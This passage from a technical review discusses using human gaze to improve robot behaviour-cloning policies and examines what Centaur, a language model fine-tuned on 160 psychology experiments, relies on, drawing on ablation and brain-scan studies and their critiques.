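D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the share of the person's gaze that fell on each patch and the share of attention the model gave it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The finished robot doesn't need an eye tracker.

On 18 real tasks, with 100 trials per task for each method, the average success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. The plain clone had the same design and the same demonstrations, so the comparison is direct. Success at placing a cup on a plate rose most, from 39% to 64%, while success at hitting a nail with a hammer rose only from 62% to 65%.

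On six of these tasks, Pani and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty and replaced the recorded gaze with other targets:

| Attention target | λ | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain clone) | 0 | 59.5% |
| Recorded gaze | 0.001 | 73.5% |
| Recorded gaze | 0.01 | 58.0% |
| Recorded gaze | 10 | 38.0% |
| Gaze estimated by software | – | 67.2% |
| Centre of the image | – | 55.5% |
| All patches equally | – | 49.5% |

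Using software to estimate where someone would look, instead of recording the demonstrators' gaze, gave more than half of the improvement, so that part can't come from anything peculiar to the demonstrators. The penalty also has to be very weak, since even λ = 0.01 removed the benefit.

The gain from gaze was about the same in familiar scenes (11 points) as in scenes where the researchers had moved objects or added distractions (10 points). If gaze helped mainly by keeping the model from relying on accidental features, the gain would probably have been larger in the changed scenes. Gaze may have helped the robot locate small targets more precisely in both.

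*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) also measures how much the patches that get most of a model's attention overlap with those that attract gaze. This resembles the alignment score, with gaze in place of φ_H. However, the gaze was synthetic, so we can learn little about any actual person from the overlap. The plain model also did better on one of the tasks.

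### Looking ahead of the hand

In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) drew a crosshair on the robot's camera image where the operator was looking. They recorded 200 demonstrations for each of six tasks with a virtual-reality headset that tracks the eyes. A small network learned to predict the gaze point, so the trained robot can draw its own crosshair.

Average success rose from 26.3% for a plain clone to 56.0%, with 50 trials per task, but success at folding a towel rose only from 42% to 44%. Guiding attention during training, as in *GazeAct*, raised the average only to 33.3% and lowered success at towel folding to 20%. But Zhou and colleagues kept the penalty strength from earlier work, and the *GazeAct* results suggest that it needs careful tuning. They also trained each policy only once, so some differences between methods may be due to chance.

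Catching a rolling ball was the task that told them most about the person's features. The success rate was 14% without a crosshair and 12% with a crosshair on the ball's current position. It was 38% with the crosshair on the ball's predicted position about half a second later, and 52% with it on the predicted human gaze. Chance could explain the difference between 38% and 52%.

The operators' eyes settled near the point where they would meet the ball almost a second before their arms moved, and the ball arrived there about half a second after the movement began. This suggests that they were acting on where the ball would be, a feature that no single camera image contains. When clearing a table, they typically looked at the next object 1.7 seconds before the gripper closed on it. A clone can predict the arm's next movement accurately without representing any of this, so the eye movements provide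 evidence that the actions alone don't.

### When gaze misleads

Where people look also depends on the equipment they use to demonstrate a task. Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, had 16 people move a fork or spoon to a cup or a knife rest. Eight used their bare hands and three kinds of robot equipment, and the other eight used their own hands with and without a headset. With bare hands, people looked mostly at the object or its destination. When they controlled a robot arm from a distance, they looked at the gripper significantly more, probably because they couldn't feel where it was. Telling people to look at the objects also changed their gaze.

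The researchers then trained clones to put the fork in the cup, using the same remotely controlled demonstrations for all of them but gaze recorded with different equipment. During training, they blended a distracting pattern into the parts of the image far from the predicted gaze. Each success rate comes from 16 trials.

| Source of gaze | Pick up | Place | Pick up, extra objects | Place, extra objects |
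|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 94% | 19% | 38% |
| Bare hands | 75% | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Hand-held robot gripper | 75% | 31% | 75% | 19% |
| Robot arm moved by hand | 38% | 63% | 31% | 50% |
| Remotely controlled arm | 0% | 19% | 0% | 19% |

The last row is the only one in which people's gaze came from the same equipment as the demonstrations. That makes it the best record of what people look at when they give such demonstrations, but the robot trained on it performed worst. Ishida and colleagues suggest that looking at the gripper adds little for a robot that already gets its gripper's position from its joints, and that gaze divided between several things is harder to predict. Whether or not these explanations are right, a higher success rate doesn't show that the clone has acquired the demonstrator's features.

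*GazeAct* and *Gaze Prompts* also used remote control, and gaze helped in both. One likely reason is that they left the rest of the image visible, so a misleading gaze point did less harm.

Even accurate gaze records show only where someone looked, and Ishida and colleagues cite cognitive science research showing that this doesn't determine what information the person took in. Someone looking at the mug could be checking its tilt, how full it is or where the handle is. They might also keep clear of the laptop without looking at it, because they remember where it is.

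### Would more varied data do the same job?

All these methods need data from people besides demonstrations. Gaze takes little effort to record once the eye tracker is in place, whereas rankings and feature traces take people's time. The methods also assume that this extra data reflects what guides people's actions. Asking people to describe their features in words, which Bobu and colleagues also suggest, would be quick, but it depends most on people knowing what they attend to. The pole-balancer Andrej Zalar, for example, couldn't write his own skill as a working program.

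Defenders of end-to-end cloning, in which one network learns everything from images to actions, reply that more varied demonstrations would be enough to teach the right features. If some demonstrations show the mug near the laptop with the lamp off, the lamp stops predicting what the person does. Bobu and colleagues accept that raw observations contain the necessary information in principle, but they object that good performance across many conditions can take thousands of demonstrations per task.

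*Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the defenders some support. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a large robot policy on 16 simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each, while pushing its features towards those of another network, the teacher. None of the 11 general-purpose vision networks they tried as teachers improved success by more than one point in familiar scenes. With distracting objects and new textures and lighting, all 11 made the policy worse, by 10 to 39 points. The only teacher that helped was a robot policy trained on demonstrations from scenes with those variations.

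To explain this, Zhang and colleagues measured whether situations with similar teacher features lead to similar actions. For each situation, they found the ten situations from the same task with the most similar features and compared the demonstrator's next 50 actions. For example, if those actions differ by 2 units on average, and actions from randomly chosen situations differ by 8, the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Across 14 teachers, this score correlated strongly with success in the altered scenes (r = 0.87). How well a teacher's features identified objects in photographs did not predict success.

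Researchers can calculate the score from demonstrations alone, without knowing φ_H. But the score doesn't distinguish nearness to the laptop from the lamp being on if the lamp is always on near the laptop.

The robot models in *GazeAct* and *Gaze Prompts* had already learned from large, varied datasets, and gaze still improved them, so the data available today don't seem to supply every useful feature. Neither these experiments nor the one with preference rankings gave the plain clone extra demonstrations that took the same human effort, so they don't show whether a person's time is better spent providing gaze or rankings or giving more demonstrations.

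Collecting more varied data also requires someone to decide what to vary. The successful teacher in Zhang's experiment had seen the same kinds of change that appeared in the test. In a kitchen, a designer would have to suspect that the lamp might influence the robot before collecting demonstrations with it switched off. This is much the same problem as listing the person's features in advance.

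## Psychology experiments: what a clone of 60,000 participants relies on

In a psychology experiment, researchers choose what participants see and can write most of it down, unlike in a kitchen, where nobody can list everything a person might be reacting to. They can then delete one part of the record at a time and check whether a clone still predicts people's choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the best-known clone of this kind.

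### One model for 160 experiments

Binz and colleagues gathered data from 160 experiments into a collection called Psych-101. It covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, in tasks such as choosing between slot machines, memorising words and sorting shapes into categories. They rewrote each participant's session as a text that gives the instructions, then what the participant saw, chose and learned on each trial.

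They then used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on these texts, with a loss that counts only the tokens of the participants' responses. If each response took one token, responses would make up about 4% of Psych-101's roughly 254 million tokens, so a loss over all the tokens would mostly train the model to write experimenters' instructions.

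The table compares Centaur's cross-entropy with that of untrained Llama and specialised cognitive models. The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists designed for one kind of task, such as a rule that raises an option's value after each reward.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
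| Slot machines with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from Psych-101 | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave the participant's response a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It outperformed them in all but one experiment.

Part of this advantage may come from having more information about each participant. Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model's parameters to all the training participants together and used them unchanged for new participants. Centaur's input includes each participant's earlier choices, so it can adjust its predictions for someone who is unusually cautious.

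Centaur also did well in rollouts, where it responded to its own earlier choices. In a slot-machine task it averaged 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people. In the *two-step task*, participants might choose a spaceship, travel to a planet and look for treasure. Some people plan ahead, some repeat whatever earned a reward, and others mix the two. Centaur's runs showed the same range of strategies, so it had not just learned to act like an average participant.

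### Does it resemble the brain?

Binz and colleagues also tested whether training on choices made Centaur's internal features better predictors of brain activity. They used brain scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear regression to predict brain activity from these features, using two blocks of the scan, and tested it on a third. This resembles the alignment measure for household robots, with brain activity in place of φ_H.

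Centaur's features consistently predicted brain activity better than Llama's did. In a second set of scans, taken while five people read sentences, training raised the correlation by only 0.007 on average, with a 95% interval that barely excluded zero.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that such a match with brain scans can arise because the model and the people do the same task. For example, if a number inside a model is high whenever a reward has just arrived, it will help to predict activity in any brain region that responds to rewards, however the model makes its choices. Da Pelo and colleagues report that models not trained on the task could also match the scans closely.

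Both models read the same text, so the shared task can't fully explain why Centaur predicted brain activity better than Llama. But Centaur is also better at predicting which button people press. It predicted activity best in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the buttons with their right hands. Some of its advantage may therefore come from predicting the button press rather than the thinking that led to it.

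### Prediction and explanation

Da Pelo and colleagues use the term *ascription fallacy* for concluding that a system works like a person because it responds like one. Different mechanisms can produce the same responses. To illustrate this, they gave five general-purpose language models a description of the two-step task. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, without any training on Psych-101. However, the test covered only 300 decisions. The researchers also estimated each probability by asking a model the same question 150 times at a setting that nearly always returns the most probable answer, which understates the model's uncertainty.

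In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) praise the data set but call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". They argue that a theory of cognition must propose mechanisms that rule out some behaviour. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict people who did as readily as it learned to predict real people, so its success doesn't explain why memory works as it does.

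This objection applies to every clone. Behaviour cloning can cover 160 experiments with one method because it doesn't need a theory of how people decide, but this also means it doesn't produce one.

### Taking the text apart

Another criticism is that Centaur may hardly use the description of the experiment. Someone who has pressed F five times in a row will often press F again, so a clone could predict well by continuing the pattern, like the driving clones that repeated their last action. In 2025, Xie and Zhu, and separately Liu and Ding, found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they reduced the text to past choices or removed the instructions. Each study covered only four experiments.

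Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a larger test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained 14 models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101 and then removed parts of the text in 32 experiments. They left out most memory experiments because replacing a word the participant has to remember with "a word" destroys the task.

One of the 32 is a game with two slot machines, F and D. The instructions explain how the machines pay out and how many choices each game allows. This is what each removal does to the text, with the average results for eight of the models in the 27 experiments that have a clear chance level:

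| Version | Instructions | A typical trial | Advantage over chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Full | You press F and get 91 points | 100% |
| Instructions removed | None | You press F and get 91 points | 84% |
| Content masked | You will respond with F or D | You press F and get some points | −12% |
| Past choices only | You will respond with F or D | You press F | −26% |

The masked version, which is the new part of the design, keeps the layout of each trial but hides what the participant saw and the result of each choice. If a model relied only on past choices and the layout, masking would not make its predictions worse.

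The last column comes from the formula

(ln k − loss after removal) / (ln k − original loss)

where k is the number of options and ln k is the cross-entropy of a random guess. In the slot-machine game, ln 2 is 0.69. Centaur's loss was 0.40 with the original text and 0.53 with masked content, so it kept 0.16/0.29, or about 55%, of its advantage.

Of the total drop from the first row to the last, 75.7% came from masking the content, 12.5% from removing the instructions and 11.7% from removing the remaining layout. Oh and Gobet call this drop a loss of learned information, but they measure it against chance, so it includes what the language models knew before they saw Psych-101.

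The results show that past choices alone are not generally enough. They don't show that past choices are unimportant, because a few extreme experiments pull the averages down. In 20 of the 27 experiments, models that saw only past choices did at least as well as chance. Oh and Gobet also tested Centaur itself with the same information removed. In its median experiment, it kept about half its advantage with masked content and about a quarter with past choices alone.

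A model can also predict better than chance and still have a loss worse than chance. Suppose it picks the right one of two options 60% of the time but always assigns 90% probability to its choice. Its cross-entropy is 0.98, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. Such overconfidence is a risk here because the training data never had phrases like "some points" in place of numbers. Masking therefore both removes information and creates a distribution shift.

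Some results suggest that the shift matters. In two experiments, models did better when trials contained only past choices than when they were masked, even though masked trials contain more text. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models treated the placeholders as real values. Training another model on masked text from the start could separate the two effects. Scrambling the chess clock's readings reduced accuracy more than training a clone without a clock did.

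### Shuffling the trials

Oh and Gobet also tested whether the models use the order of trials only where it matters. In one experiment, people pick the odd one out of three objects. Each set is independent, so the order of earlier trials should make no difference. In the other, people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and each offer depends on their previous answer.

The researchers shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The probabilities hardly changed in the first experiment, where trial order should not matter, but did change in the second, where it should. However, a model that ignored earlier trials altogether would also pass the first test, and the researchers tested only one experiment of each kind.

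### When size matters

Training on Psych-101 improved predictions of new participants in known experiments far more than increasing model size did. Across the eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely, the training lowered cross-entropy by 0.188 on average. Going from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters within one model family lowered cross-entropy by only 0.019.

Smaller models could match Centaur when the researchers trained them with higher-rank adapters. Like Binz and colleagues, they left the original weights fixed and trained *adapters*, which add a correction to each table of weights. The correction is the product of two thin tables whose width is the *rank*. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 numbers to train, and one of rank 32 has 64,000. To match Centaur, a model needed 8 billion parameters at rank 4, 3 billion at rank 8, and 0.6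 billion at rank 32. The comparison uses a rerun of Centaur on newer software, and this rerun scored slightly worse than the published version.

On 18 experiments that were not in Psych-101, the eight models' cross-entropies ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, a much wider spread than the 0.509 to 0.537 on known experiments. The largest model in each family did best on the new experiments. All 14 trained models beat the best untrained one on known experiments, but only three did on new ones.

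Even a small model can learn how people behave in a particular task from thousands of recorded sessions. In an unfamiliar task, the model has to rely more on what it learned from ordinary text, and larger models have learned more from that text. A clone can therefore estimate people's policy very well in the 160 experiments it was trained on but poorly in a new one.

### How predictable are people?

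The *noise ceiling* is the best predictive score that the randomness in people's choices allows. For the cyclist at the canal bridge, it is a cross-entropy of 0.61 if nothing else explains her turns. A theory that scores 0.62 therefore leaves almost nothing to explain, but a score of 0.69 means that the theory is missing something.

Measuring the ceiling directly would require the same person to face the same situation many times without remembering it. Oh and Gobet propose using their clones to estimate it. Models of very different sizes score almost the same on known experiments, and each doubling of the training data helps less than the one before, as expected near a ceiling. On this reading, the clone estimates how predictable people are in an experiment but does not show how they make their choices.

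A clone's score is only a lower bound on how predictable people are. All the models are given the same texts, so if a choice depended on how tired the participant was, every model would miss it. Oh and Gobet also acknowledge that the limit may come from the training method. In chess, Maia-3 later predicted moves that earlier clones had missed.

Other estimates of the ceiling have problems too. Centaur's developers compared the model with standard estimates in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between immediate and delayed rewards. Centaur exceeded both estimates, so neither was a true ceiling. It did so by using patterns across a person's choices, which the estimates didn't account for. When it had to predict each choice separately, it reached only about half the estimated ceiling.

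A good clone can also help researchers improve a theory by showing which predictable choices the theory failed to predict. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether four experts of differing reliability recommended each one. They began with a rule suggested by another language model: pick the product with more recommendations, and use the best expert to break ties. On a measure that rises with errors and extra parameters, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

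The researchers looked at the ten choices where Centaur's predictions had the largest advantage. They found people choosing a product with fewer recommendations but the support of a better expert. They therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average. Each recommendation counts for

(1 − σ) + σ × w

where w is 1 for the best expert, then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and σ is the weight that a person puts on expertise. If only the best expert recommends product A and only the two weakest recommend B, then A scores 1 and B scores 2 − 1.625σ. Someone with σ above about 0.62 will usually choose A.

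The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and is human-readable. The researchers revised it after looking at some of the choices they used to score it, so choices from new participants would be a better test. Still, the formula is a specific hypothesis about φ_H, which Centaur's predictions alone did not provide.

### From the clone's features to the participants'

Removing an input tests whether a clone uses it, whereas the probes in the chess experiments showed only that information was present. But the results still describe φ_R, and φ_H could differ for several reasons.

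Removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage by only 16%, but a participant who had never read them might not know what to do. The models had already trained on other people's sessions from the same experiments, so they could often identify the task from its trials.

Conversely, the clone may use past choices when the person doesn't. Suppose someone has repeatedly taken $10 today over $15 next month. A clone can infer that the person is impatient and predict the next choice. The person can make that choice out of the same impatience, without remembering the earlier ones.

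The removals are also too coarse to distinguish some strategies. In a task where people sort shapes into two categories, masking the shapes will hurt both a clone that relies on colour and one that compares each shape with remembered examples. A researcher could tell these clones apart by changing only the colour, and could then make the same change for the participants.

Even then, people and Centaur may not be doing quite the same task. Orr and colleagues point out that many participants saw pictures or had to respond quickly, while Centaur was given a text description afterwards, and that nobody has tested people on the text versions. Researchers who did so could remove the same sentence for both people and Centaur. If hiding the points changed Centaur's choices of slot machine but not people's, Centaur would be relying on a feature that those people had ignored.
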